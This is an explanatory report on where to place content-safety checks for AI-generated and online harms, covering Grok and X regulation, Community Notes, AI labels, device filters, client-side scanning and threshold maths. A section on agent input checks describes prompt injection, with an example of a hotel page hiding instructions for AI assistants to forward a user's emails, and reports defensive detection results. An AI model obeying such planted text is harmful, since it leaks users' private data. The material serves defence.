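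An EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect in the first week of December. Vergnolle questions whether new prohibitions are more useful than vigorously enforcing the existing law, which already required X to assess such risks.

In the UK, Ofcom opened its case on 12 January. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, says the investigation is still open and now focuses on X's duties to protect people from illegal content. Ofcom set aside the part about children's access to pornography after X fixed a fault in its age checks, without deciding whether X had broken the law. By 14 October, Ofcom had not issued a provisional notice of contravention, and it planned another update before the end of the year. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

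Ofcom is investigating X, the platform, and determined in February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this investigation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications determined xAI out of jurisdiction for investigation into X*. The law firm Katten explains in *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms* that the UK's Online Safety Act treats AI-generated content that users share on a platform like any other post, but leaves out some chatbots that talk to only one user at a time. The Act therefore applies more easily to Grok's public replies than to pictures someone makes in private.

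A private lawsuit is aimed at the generator instead. The Labour MP Jess Asato, who wants Grok to stop producing sexualized pictures of her, has asked for a court order that would make xAI build in permanent safeguards, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok making...*

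## Screening at consumption, by labels, device filters and agent input checks

If a generator makes a harmful picture and a platform publishes it, the remaining checks are those between the post and the person or AI agent that opens it. A notice, such as a label or fact-check, adds information but leaves the content visible. A filter on a device or account hides content from one user. An input check examines a web page or file before an AI agent acts on it.

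### What Community Notes prevent

On X, volunteers write short notes, usually with sources, about posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other have rated it helpful.

Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, tracked the reposts of 237,677 posts with at least one proposed note for 36 hours each. They matched posts whose notes appeared publicly with similar posts whose notes never did. A displayed note reduced later reposts by 62.0% on average. The effect grew from 38.6% in the first hour to 68.2% in the twelfth.

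Total reposts fell by only 15.3%, because the median note appeared 18.1 hours after the post, when most of the reposting was over. The researchers estimate that if every note had appeared after two hours, total reposts would have fallen by 53.1%. Notes that appeared after more than 24 hours made no significant difference to the total. (The 15.3% seems to give every post equal weight. The average post got 1,793 reposts instead of a predicted 2,239, a drop of 20%, so the notes did somewhat better on the larger posts.)

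Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, also measured views. They followed 40,078 posts from March to June 2023, of which 6,757 received a public note. For each post with a note, they combined posts without one into a composite that had spread in the same way until the note appeared, then compared the post with the composite over the next 48 hours.

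| Measure | Change after the note appeared | Change over the post's whole life |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | −46.1% | −11.6% |
| Likes | −44.1% | −13.3% |
| Replies | −21.9% | −6.9% |
| Views | −13.5% | −5.5% |

The effect on reposts is smaller than in the other study, perhaps because the data are older. Chuai and colleagues found that notes reduced later reposts by about 25% in the programme's first two months and by about 70% after 21 months. Both teams also tested their methods where a note should have had no effect, and found no effect.

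The small drop in views understates the effect of notes, because people who see a post after its note appears also see the correction. In the published averages, a noted post had about 1.7 million views before its note and 1.0 million afterwards, so a little over a third of the views came with a correction. Counts of views and reposts don't measure whether those readers believed it.

Some authors also take their posts down. Chuai and colleagues estimate that a public note roughly doubles the odds of deletion.

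### Faster notes, written by AI

Part of the delay comes from writing the note and part from rating it. *Beyond the Crowd* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) examined 30,791 notes on health posts. The first note took a median of 10.4 hours, and the first verdict on whether it was helpful took another 7.2. Raters never reached a verdict on 87.9% of the notes. *Better with Experience* (2026), which covers health posts with pictures or video, reports a shorter wait for the first note, 6.1 to 7.1 hours, but a similar wait for the verdict.

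AI can reduce the time it takes to write notes. X has let outside developers run AI note writers since September 2025, and also runs its own. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the team that runs the programme, reports that X's own writer produced 52% of the notes shown publicly in June 2026. On posts where it and someone else both proposed a note, it was first 60% of the time. The number of notes shown each day has grown by 86% since AI writers joined.

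People still rate the notes, and R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that AI-written notes waited a median of 6.0 hours for a verdict, only slightly less than the 6.3 hours for human-written ones. Posts entered the largest group of candidates offered to AI writers a median of about three hours after publication. Adding six hours for rating gives a total delay of roughly nine hours, half the earlier 18. A note after nine hours would prevent more reposts than one after 18, but fewer than the 53% estimated for a note after two hours.

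The evidence on the quality of AI-written notes is mostly favourable. In a field test reported in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) compared 1,614 notes written by an AI system with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Politically central raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. This advantage shrank towards both political extremes, especially on the right. But X showed a smaller share of the AI notes (13.07%) than of the human ones (18.02%), at least partly because the AI notes usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings.

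R Street Institute found the opposite, with 18.0% of AI notes shown and 8.9% of human notes. It counted all notes on the platform from September 2025 to March 2026, including human notes on obscure posts that few people rate. Li and Bakker's comparison is the better test of quality, while R Street Institute's shows more about what readers see.

Raters may partly reward good prose. Wu and colleagues used AI judges to re-examine human-written notes that raters had found helpful, and only about 73% passed the judges' tests of relevance, correctness and helpfulness. The AI judges make mistakes too, but if raters do confuse fluency with accuracy, AI writers will benefit.

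Relying heavily on a few writers is another risk. Indicator found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. If one of them gets a type of story wrong, it may repeat the error on hundreds of posts before raters notice. In the field test, the AI writer had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, so it may not help much with a fake photograph of an arrest.

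### Labels on AI-generated content

A platform can label a picture as soon as it detects that the picture is synthetic, without waiting for volunteers to agree. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 7,579 Americans, who saw a misleading AI-generated image with or without a label. Labels reduced belief in the image's claim by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. They reduced stated willingness to share by less, 0.15 and 0.11.

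The label "AI-generated" reduced belief by 0.14 standard deviations, and "manipulated" reduced it by 0.27. A label that combined the AI origin with a warning that the image could mislead people reduced belief by 0.34. However, a platform needs more than a watermark to justify the stronger wording.

Every image in those experiments was misleading, so the experiments couldn't show whether labels also make people doubt true claims. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested this by showing 1,354 people in the EU and the United States a mix of true and false claims with AI-generated and human-made images. For false claims with AI images, labels slightly raised the share that people correctly rejected, from 82.1% to 84.9%.

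But people also became less willing to believe true claims illustrated with AI images, and more willing to believe false claims illustrated with real photographs. They seem to have taken the label as a sign that the claim was false, and its absence as a sign that it was true.

To measure the overall effect, the researchers used a standard score for discernment:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H and F are the shares of true and false claims that a person believes, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A score of 0 means that the person can't tell true from false. The average was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. For someone of average caution in this study, that roughly means believing 41% of true claims and 24% of false ones without labels, and 40% and 25% with them. People were therefore very slightly worse at telling true from false with labels, though the difference was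 only just statistically significant.

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect*, measured the same side effect with 877 Instagram users in Germany. Labels made AI images seem 0.27 standard deviations less authentic, and made unlabelled images in the same feed seem more authentic by about a fifth of that amount. Some unlabelled images were genuine, so believing them more was an improvement, but others were fakes that the labelling had missed.

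These numbers give a rough idea of how many fakes a platform has to label before labelling helps. If it labels a share s of them, the average change in how authentic fakes seem is

−0.27 × s + 0.054 × (1 − s)

The average change in trust in fakes is zero when s, the share labelled, is one sixth. Below that, the extra trust in unlabelled fakes outweighs the reduced trust in labelled ones. If a platform detects 36% of fakes, as in the earlier watermark example, average trust falls by 0.06, less than a quarter of the fall from labelling them all. The side effect may vary with the share of pictures labelled, but the experiment tested only one share, half of the AI images.

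Labels on text have similarly modest effects. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, gave 3,861 British adults a news article about universal basic income. A label crediting the article to ChatGPT lowered its perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale but didn't change support for the policy. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found no significant effect on persuasion among 1,601 Americans. The Debrief describes a study of science posts in which an AI label sometimes made misinformation seem more credible and correct information less so.

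A label is therefore a weak defence against the fake arrest photograph, though it helps a little if the platform labels most such pictures. It does almost nothing against a fake nude of a classmate, because the picture humiliates her even when every viewer knows it is fake.

### Filters on a device or an account

Apple's Communication Safety feature uses a classifier on the phone to check pictures that a child sends or receives in Messages. If a picture seems to contain nudity, the phone blurs it and warns the child, who can usually still choose to look.

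Many messaging services use end-to-end encryption, in which only the devices of the people in a conversation can decrypt the messages. The company that carries the messages therefore can't run a classifier on their contents on its servers. The recipient's phone has to decrypt a picture to display it, so a filter on the phone can examine the picture then. Unlike hash matching, the filter can also catch a newly generated fake.

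The filter is private as long as the result stays on the phone. Apple originally planned to notify the parents of children under 13 who chose to view or send a flagged picture. Critics warned that this could endanger children with abusive parents, and Apple dropped the notification before releasing the feature.

Keeping the result on the device also limits the harm from mistakes. Even if the filter blurred ten harmless pictures for every nude it caught, the child would need only a tap to view each harmless one.

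Parental controls let an adult restrict a child's account or device, for instance by blocking certain apps or turning on a stricter content filter. They work only if the adult sets them up and the child doesn't use a friend's phone. A filter that blocks all sexual content may also block advice for victims of abuse.

Services that can't rely on a parent may try to estimate a user's age from a face or from how the person uses the account. The US standards agency NIST reported in 2024 that the best algorithm it tested on visa photographs was wrong by 3.1 years on average. If the errors were normally distributed, a standard deviation of four years would give about the same average error.

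| Estimated age needed to pass | 16-year-olds who pass | 22-year-olds who fail |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 31% | 16% |
| 25 | 1% | 77% |

A service that wants to keep out nearly all 16-year-olds has to ask most 22-year-olds for further proof of age, such as an identity document. That protects children but reduces adults' privacy, and some adults have no suitable document. A mild default, such as blurring that an adult can switch off, makes it less serious to mistake an adult for a child or a child for an adult.

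### When the phone reports what it finds

A phone could also alert a company or the police when it finds suspected child sexual abuse material. This is called client-side scanning. It would let authorities detect illegal pictures in encrypted messages without weakening the encryption, but it would also make false positives more harmful. If a classifier wrongly flagged 0.1% of a billion harmless pictures a day, a local filter would cause a million unnecessary taps, while a reporting system would send a million private pictures to strangers.

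In 2021 Apple proposed a narrower version, which would have matched photographs on their way to its cloud storage against a list of hashes of known abuse images. In *Bugs in Our Pockets*, Abelson, Anderson and other security researchers (2021) objected mainly that such a system is a surveillance tool whose target can change. Someone who altered the list could make phones look for political cartoons or leaked documents, and users couldn't tell, because the hashes don't reveal what the original pictures showed.

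They also objected that the system would search everyone's private files without suspicion, whereas police normally need a reason to search one person's. They doubted it would catch careful offenders. Offenders can study software on a phone, so they could learn to alter pictures until they no longer matched, or craft harmless-looking pictures that triggered false alerts about someone else.

Defenders of scanning replied that good design could control these risks. Apple's plan used only hashes that child-protection organisations in at least two countries had supplied, and nobody would have reviewed an account until it had about 30 matches. Two British security officials, Levy and Robinson (2022), argued in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* that similar safeguards could make scanning safe in many situations, and that doing nothing also leaves children at risk.

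The safeguards make it harder for one government to add pictures in secret, but they help much less if a parliament openly orders a longer list, because the system that could obey the order would already be on every phone. They also work best for known images. Detecting new images or grooming (an adult building a child's trust in order to abuse them) takes a classifier, which makes more mistakes and has no list that outsiders could audit. Apple abandoned its plan in December 2022 and kept Communication Safety. According to a comment quoted by Tsai (2025) in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*, Communication Safety is meant to protect children from sending or receiving nudity, while the EU's proposals are meant to catch adults who share abuse material.

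EU law currently permits some scanning but doesn't require it. Until 3 April 2028, an interim regulation adopted in July 2026 lets providers scan messages that aren't end-to-end encrypted, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). The European Commission's 2022 proposal for a permanent law would have covered encrypted messages too, but negotiators have provisionally excluded them. The negotiators still disagree about whether voluntary scanning may look for new material and grooming.

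*EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the European Parliament wants providers to scan only the messages of specific targets, with a judge's approval, and that the Commission and the member states' governments oppose this. Talks in late September ended without agreement, and the next round is due on 8 December. Parliament's restriction would answer the objection to searching everyone, but it would miss offenders whom nobody yet suspects.

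### Web pages and files that an agent reads

A person who reads a hostile web page usually has time to doubt it before acting, but an AI agent may not. Language models receive their instructions and the material they work on as one stream of text, so a sentence on a web page can affect an agent much as a request from its user would. Planting text to exploit this is called prompt injection. Suppose someone asks an agent to compare hotels, and one hotel's page contains instructions, hidden from human visitors, for AI assistants to forward the user's emails. If the agent has access to the mailbox and follows the instructions, it can send the emails within seconds.

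The best time to check the page is therefore after the software fetches it and before the model reads it. There is no guarantee that anyone screened the page earlier, because anyone can publish a website. The page may also break no platform rules, since the same text is harmless to a human reader.

Meta tested such a check in *LlamaFirewall* (2025). Its small classifier caught 97.5% of the attacks in a set of English prompts, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless text. It was less effective on a benchmark of agent tasks with planted instructions, where it cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 7.5%. Adding a larger model that checked whether the agent was still pursuing the user's goal lowered the rate to 1.75%, but the agent then completed 42.7% of its tasks instead of 47.7%.

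Other providers' figures from 2025 are hard to compare because each company wrote its own attacks. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* reports that a monitor for its browsing agent missed one of 77 attempts. With so few attempts, the true miss rate could be as high as 7%. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* reports that new safeguards reduced the success rate of attacks on its browser agent from 23.6% to 11.2%. By November 2025, a newer model and better safeguards had reduced the rate to about 1% in a test against an attacker that adapted its attempts. Anthropic's figures aren't detection rates for a classifier, because they measure the whole system, including the model's training to ignore attacks.

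Even a false-positive rate of 1% is a problem for an agent that reads a lot. If it opens 50 harmless pages during a task, the chance of at least one wrong flag is about 40%. If one page in 10,000 is hostile, only about one flag in 100 is correct. An agent that stopped work at every flag would be nearly useless for research.

A milder response is to let the agent read the flagged page but take away its access to email, files and payments until the user approves. A wrong flag then causes only a short interruption, and an attack that does manipulate the agent can do less damage. The same restriction can apply by default to any task that doesn't need those permissions, which protects the user even when the classifier misses an attack.

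### The last check available

Sometimes nobody can check content before it reaches the recipient. If someone makes a fake nude with a downloaded model and sends it through an encrypted messenger, no provider sees the request and no platform can read the message. The recipient's phone is then the only place where a classifier could run without reporting to anyone. A filter there works well for a recipient who doesn't want the picture, such as a teenager being harassed by a stranger.

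A device filter does much less for the person depicted than for the viewer. Suppose someone sends the picture to a group chat of 30 classmates, 18 of them have a filter switched on, and half of those tap to look anyway. The picture is still seen by 21 classmates. Only a check on the sender's phone could have kept all 21 from seeing it, and a sender who made the picture on purpose would tap past the warning.

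Screening at consumption can protect users from content they would rather avoid, or from text that their agents shouldn't obey, but it can't protect other people from a user who sought out harmful content. For example, a label or filter won't stop someone who asked for help with a toxin if that person controls it.

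## Dividing the work among the stages, with worked examples

Where to place a check depends on which stages can still prevent the harm and how serious mistakes would be at each of them. The procedure below covers these two questions in order.

1. Describe how the harm comes about: how many people need to receive the output, what they have to do with it, and how quickly.
2. List the stages the output passes through and who controls each one.
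3. Estimate the share of the harm that a check at each stage could still prevent.
4. Estimate the cost of a wrong block and the harm of a miss.
5. Set a threshold from those estimates.
6. Choose an action, which may be milder than a block.
7. Measure the results, and move or adjust the check if the estimates were wrong.

Control in step 2 means the power to act on a single item. In a risk assessment for the European Commission, Google (2025) points out that if someone posts illegal content in a social media app, Google's app store can only remove the whole app, along with every legitimate post in it. The app's developer can remove just that post, so the check belongs with the developer.

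### The threshold rule

Let p be the probability that an item is harmful, given the evidence available at that stage. F is the cost of a wrong block, H is the harm of a miss, and s is the share of that harm that a block can still prevent. Blocking the item has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. Letting it through allows an expected p × s × H of harm that a block would have prevented. Any harm already done is the same either way, so it drops out. Blocking is the better choice when

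p × s × H > (1 − p) × F, which means p > F/(F + sH)

This formula has the same form as the earlier one for a platform that fears fines, but there F stood for the fine and the losses were only the platform's own. Here F and H should include losses to everyone. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the general rule, without the factor s, for classifiers whose two kinds of error cause different losses. In Elkan's example, a bank can sensibly refuse a large credit card payment even when it is probably legitimate.

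The table gives the thresholds when a miss does 1,000 times as much harm as a wrong block (F = 1, H = 1,000).

| Share still preventable (s) | Example | Block above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check before delivery or publication | 0.10% |
| 0.29 | Removal of every harmful post 24 hours after it appears, as in the earlier delay table | 0.34% |
| 0.01 | Removal after nearly everyone has seen the post | 9.1% |

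Among borderline cases, the check blocks about 1,000 harmless items for each harmful one at the first threshold, and ten at the last.

The estimate of H is the weak point, especially for weapons, where nobody has good data. A tenfold error in H moves a low threshold almost tenfold. The rule is still useful for working backward from a threshold. A provider that blocks at 0.10% before delivery is treating a miss as about 1,000 times as bad as a wrong block, and its critics can argue about that number instead of about the classifier.

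The estimate of s should also allow for substitutes. If four out of five blocked users would get the same help from another model, a block before delivery prevents only a fifth of the harm.

### Turning a score into a probability

Developers usually can't use a classifier's score directly in the rule. Suppose they train a classifier on equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages, and it gives a new message a score of 90%. If half of all messages were harmful, the odds that this one is harmful would be 9 to 1. In real traffic, where 1 message in 10,000 is harmful, the odds fall to 9 in 9,999, a probability of about 0.09%. That is just below the 0.10% threshold, so the check should let the message through. On a service where 1 message in 100 is harmful, the same score would mean a probability of about 8%.

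Elkan proved a formula for this correction, assuming that only the base rate has changed. Attackers who adapt their wording break that assumption. Some classifiers also give scores that are too extreme, though they rank items in roughly the right order. A safer method is to have people label a sample of real items in each band of scores, then place the threshold at the band where the harmful share reaches F/(F + sH). This takes a lot of labelling when the threshold is low, because 10,000 items from a band where 0.10% are harmful will include only about ten harmful ones.

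### When later evidence makes up for lost time

Later stages can prevent less of the harm, but they often have better evidence. Suppose a platform receives a million posts, of which 1,000 are harmful. A check at upload catches 70% of the harmful posts and wrongly blocks 2% of the harmless ones. A check that waits for captions, replies and user reports catches 95% and wrongly blocks 0.1%, but by then only 60% of the harm is still preventable.

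With F = 1 and H = 100, the upload check prevents 70,000 units of harm and causes about 20,000 through wrong blocks, a net benefit of 50,000. The later check prevents 57,000 and causes about 1,000, a net benefit of 56,000, so it is slightly better. With H = 1,000, the upload check is better, with a net benefit of about 680,000 compared with 569,000 for the later check. The two are equal when H is about 146.

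Even with perfect evidence, the later check can't prevent more than 60% of the harm, which is less than the mediocre upload check prevents. It can do better overall only by making fewer mistakes, and those mistakes hardly affect the total when the harm is severe. When the harm falls on a single recipient, a check after delivery can prevent almost none of it. For less severe harm, the platform can use both checks, with an upload threshold high enough that the first blocks only clear cases and leaves the rest to the second.

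### Choosing among several actions

The rule compares blocking with doing nothing, but a platform usually has milder options, each with its own F and s. The figures below are invented, with H = 100.

| Action | s | F | Better than nothing above | Best option when p is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.0% | 2.0–5.1% |
| Reduced reach | 0.8 | 4 | 4.8% | 5.1–23% |
| Block | 1 | 10 | 9.1% | Above 23% |

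Blocking a post is better than doing nothing once p passes 9.1%, but reducing its reach is better than blocking it until p reaches 23%. Moving from reduced reach to a block prevents another 20 units of harm if the post is harmful and causes another 6 if it isn't, so the threshold for blocking is 6/(6 + 20), or 23%. A platform that compares each action only with doing nothing will therefore block too many posts.

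### What a second layer adds

The usual argument for several checks is that their miss rates multiply. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the probability that an attack succeeds is the product of the miss rates if the layers fail independently. Two checks that each miss 10% of harmful items would then together miss 1%. If they fail on the same items, they together miss 10%, and the second check adds nothing. The assumption of independence can therefore greatly change the estimated risk. In an example from *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), it brings the probability of failure down to one in ten billion.

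For two checks with the same miss rate m, the joint miss rate is

m² + φ × m × (1 − m)

where φ is the correlation between their misses, 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always fail together.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this correlation on 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, 560 of which should be blocked. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the 560, and 5.2% got past both, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. When one of these judges was paired with 174 text-matching rules, which missed 13.4% on their own, 1.3% got past both, close to the 1.4% expected if the misses were independent.

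When Yang counted referrals to a human as misses, the median correlation was 0.43 between two judges and 0.01 between the rules and a judge. At those correlations, if each check missed 10% of cases, 4.9% would get past both judges, and 1.1% would get past both a judge and the rules.

These results don't show that simple rules are a good defence. The default rules missed 53% of the harmful actions in a field they didn't cover. No attacker was trying to get past the checks, and someone who knows the rules can word an action so that none of them matches. The best pair had only seven joint misses, so Yang reports finding no dependence, which is weaker than showing independence.

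A team choosing a second check should test each candidate on the items the current checks miss, because a candidate's overall accuracy can be misleading. For example, an extra pack of rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's own misses by a fifth, but it caught nothing that any combination of three judges had let through.

It is less clear whether buying judges from different companies helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they come from the same developer or are individually accurate. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives an example in which a mixed group of models averaging 72% accuracy answers a question correctly while a group averaging 81% gets it wrong, because nearly all the GPT models in the more accurate group make the same mistake. But Yang found no clear advantage for judges from different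 vendors. Adding a check that uses another kind of evidence, such as an account's history or a report from the person depicted, seems more likely to help than adding a language model from another company.

A layer that acts late prevents less harm than its catch rate suggests. Suppose a provider misses 10% of harmful items and a platform later finds 90% of those. If the platform acts before publication, 1% of the harm remains. If it acts when only 29% of the harm from those items is still preventable, 7.4% remains. Wrong blocks also add up across layers. If either check can block an item and each wrongly blocks 0.1% of acceptable items, together they may wrongly block up to 0.2%.

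### A private assistant

In the first placement, a provider runs an assistant that could help with weapons or hacking. Only the user reads the answers, so there is no distribution stage and the user controls the consumption stage. We count wrongly blocking an ordinary user's question as one unit of harm. We assume that a harmful answer about weapons does 100,000 units of harm, a harmful answer about hacking does 1,000, blocking a security professional does 20, and wrongly closing an account does 1,000.

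| Decision | F | H | s | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block weapons help before delivery | 1 | 100,000 | 1 | 0.001% |
| Block hacking help before delivery, ordinary user | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.10% |
| Block hacking help before delivery, security professional | 20 | 1,000 | 1 | 2.0% |
| Close the account after a weapons answer | 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.1% |
| Close the account after a hacking answer | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 91% |

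The generation stage should block harmful output before it is delivered. For weapons, the blocking threshold is so low that no classifier can be precise, so in practice the provider will block whole subtopics. A cascade of classifiers limits the computing needed. For hacking, the right threshold for a professional is about 20 times the one for an ordinary user, which is a reason to verify professionals instead of setting one compromise threshold for everybody.

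Account review should come second, with a person reading the record. One suspicious exchange about hacking will rarely justify 91% confidence, but a pattern across many exchanges can. If the user is in the middle of a long project, closing the account may prevent most of the remaining steps, so the assumed s of 0.1 is too low in that case. Labeling the answer would do nothing to stop the user.

A comparable open-weight model would change the answer for hacking. If it could serve four-fifths of blocked users, s would fall to 0.2 and the threshold for professionals would rise from 2.0% to 9.1%. The threshold for weapons would rise fivefold, but only to 0.005%, so the provider would still block nearly everything it blocks now.

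The placement also changes if the assistant can take actions as well as answer questions. An agent can delete a company's live database with a single command, as Yang notes, so the check has to run before each action. Rules are more useful for checking actions than conversation, because destructive commands take fewer forms than harmful questions.

### An image generator that posts to a public feed

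In the second placement, one company runs both the generator and the feed, as with Grok on X. Suppose the generator makes 100,000 images a day and 3,000 are intimate fakes of real people, about the share that Fontana and colleagues confirmed in their Grok data. A check before publication catches 95% of the fakes and wrongly refuses 2% of the other images. A wrong refusal does 1 unit of harm and a published fake does 200.

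The check misses 150 fakes, which do 30,000 units of harm, and its 1,940 wrong refusals bring the daily total to about 32,000. Now suppose the company instead publishes everything, and its reviewers remove every fake within a few hours and never make a mistake. If 30% of the harm is still preventable by then, the remaining harm is 420,000 units a day, 13 times as much.

The company should therefore block intimate fakes before publication. It also shouldn't give the blocked picture to the requester privately, since the requester could send it to the victim's classmates. Refusing revealing edits of other people's posts, as suggested earlier for Grok, could be a second layer. This check uses different evidence from an image classifier, so the two should miss fewer of the same fakes. The company would still need user reports and takedown for the fakes that get past both.

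A fake news photograph needs different treatment because the caption often determines whether it deceives anyone. The company knows which pictures its own model made, so it can label all of them without a detector. YouTube videos made with Google's Veo generator similarly carry a watermark and a label, according to Google. For pictures of public figures in invented events, the company could deliver the image privately and make posting it a separate step, so that the caption can be checked before the post becomes public.

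If intimate fakes fell below about ten in 100,000 images, this check's wrong refusals would do more harm than the check prevented. The company would then need a higher threshold or a better classifier, but it should first find out whether the check itself was deterring abusers.

### A platform that receives other companies' output

In the third placement, a platform controls upload, ranking and takedown, and can add labels for readers. It can't read the prompts or change the models.

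The platform should block an image at upload only when the evidence is strong, such as a match to the hash of a confirmed abuse image. If the person in an intimate picture credibly reports it, the platform should hide the picture while it investigates. For a news photograph that may be fake, the platform should use the milder actions in the table above, adding a label when the probability of fakery is low and reducing the photograph's reach when it is moderate.

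Human reviewers should then take the posts where a decision can prevent the most harm. Suppose one flagged post is 90% likely to be harmful and will get another 200 views, while a second is 20% likely to be harmful and will get another 50,000. If each view does equal harm, reviewing the first post prevents an expected 180 harmful views and reviewing the second prevents 10,000. A queue ranked by the classifier's score would put them in the wrong order. The ranking also has to account for harm per view, or a fake nude with 20 likely viewers will never reach a reviewer.

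If fakes spread faster, the platform would shift effort from takedown towards upload checks, because reviewers would have less harm left to prevent by the time they acted. A rule against all nudity would let an upload classifier block far more fakes, but the classifier would also block consensual pictures that adults post. If the content moved to encrypted messages, the platform could no longer run any of its three checks.

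### Testing before the check blocks anyone

A new classifier should first score real traffic without blocking anything. People can then label a sample of what it would have blocked to measure its precision before its mistakes affect users. The written rules need testing too. According to YouTube's *Report March 2026* (2026), a small team of experienced moderators first tries out new guidelines. If the team is accurate enough, YouTube extends the test to moderators with other backgrounds and languages, and their findings help to train its models.

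A silent run can't show how attackers will adapt, because it never blocks them. It also lets harmful items through, so for severe harms the old check should keep blocking while the new one runs silently beside it.

To estimate misses, someone has to review items that the classifier didn't flag. In the earlier chatbot example, a check misses 50 harmful exchanges out of 10 million, so a random sample of 25,000 unflagged exchanges would probably contain none of them. If 40 of the 50 were among the 100,000 exchanges that scored just below the threshold, a random sample of 25,000 from that band would contain about ten, giving an estimate of 40 for the band. It would not find the other ten misses, which scored lower. Testers can look for such gaps by adding known attacks to the traffic, though this finds only the kinds of attack they have thought of.

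The team also has to decide how to count referrals to a human. One of Yang's judges returned "review" for 47 of the 560 harmful actions. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those counted as caught and 9.8% if they counted as missed. A company without human reviewers should use the 9.8% figure.

### Measuring exposure instead of removals

YouTube removed about 11 million videos between April and June 2026, and automated systems first flagged 98.6% of them, according to Free Press Journal's *Digital Content Under Scrutiny* (2026). Neither number measures how many people watched the videos. The total could rise because detection improved, because people uploaded more harmful videos, or because the rules became stricter. The 98.6% figure excludes harmful videos that YouTube never found, and it would rise to 100% if YouTube ignored all user reports.

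A removal count also gives every video equal weight, regardless of its views. YouTube reported removing 7,316 videos in the European Union in one category of manipulative conduct. Of these, 630 had no views and 612 had more than 10,000 each, or at least 6.1 million in total, but the two groups add almost the same amount to the count. Speed targets have the same flaw. Google gives the example of two videos removed within 24 hours, one after 100 views and the other after a million.

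YouTube's violative view rate, the share of views that go to rule-breaking videos, avoids these flaws. Google put it at around 0.1% in August 2025. Google paid for an assessment of the method, *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021), and quotes its verdict that the method is "thoroughly sensible and statistically sound".

The rate can change even when viewers' exposure doesn't. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* records that stricter rules on online gambling slightly raised the rate in 2025, because some previously acceptable videos now counted as violations. *YouTube to change how it counts video views* (Combs, 2026) reports a change to view counting on 24 August 2026 that might raise many creators' numbers. If all views rose in proportion, the rate would stay the same, but more removed videos would pass 10,000 views. A platform that changes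 a definition should report figures under both the old and new definitions for a while.

Smaller platforms can use the same method, but the estimate will be rough. If reviewers check the videos in 10,000 sampled views and find ten violations, the true rate could be from about 0.05% to 0.18%. A sample of that size is too small to reliably detect a fall from 0.12% to 0.09%. A chatbot provider can sample answers instead of views and estimate the share that gave forbidden help.

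### Logging delays and reversals

For each harmful item, a platform should record when the user published it, when the first warning sign appeared, when someone decided the case, when the action took effect, and how many views the item had at each point. If most of the delay comes before the first warning, the platform needs better detection. If most of it comes afterwards, while the case waits in a queue, hiring more reviewers or reviewing cases in a better order will help more than improving the classifier. A provider can keep the same record for accounts, counting answers delivered instead of views.

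Overturned decisions can reveal both wrongful removals and wrongful refusals to remove, because people complain about both. *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, a question to the European Commission (Arimont, 2026), cites HateAid's finding that 24% of its internal complaints about negative decisions succeeded in 2024 but only 7.2% in 2025. Such a fall could mean that platforms decided more cases correctly the first time, or that they reconsidered them less carefully. HateAid's first reports succeeded about as often in both years, so better first decisions probably explain little of the fall.

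A blind review of a random sample, as described earlier, avoids this ambiguity. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives the precision of the company's removals as more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so up to about one removal in ten on Facebook and one in eight on Instagram was wrong. A team that tracks precision alongside exposure can tell whether a lower threshold is preventing more harm or only removing more posts.
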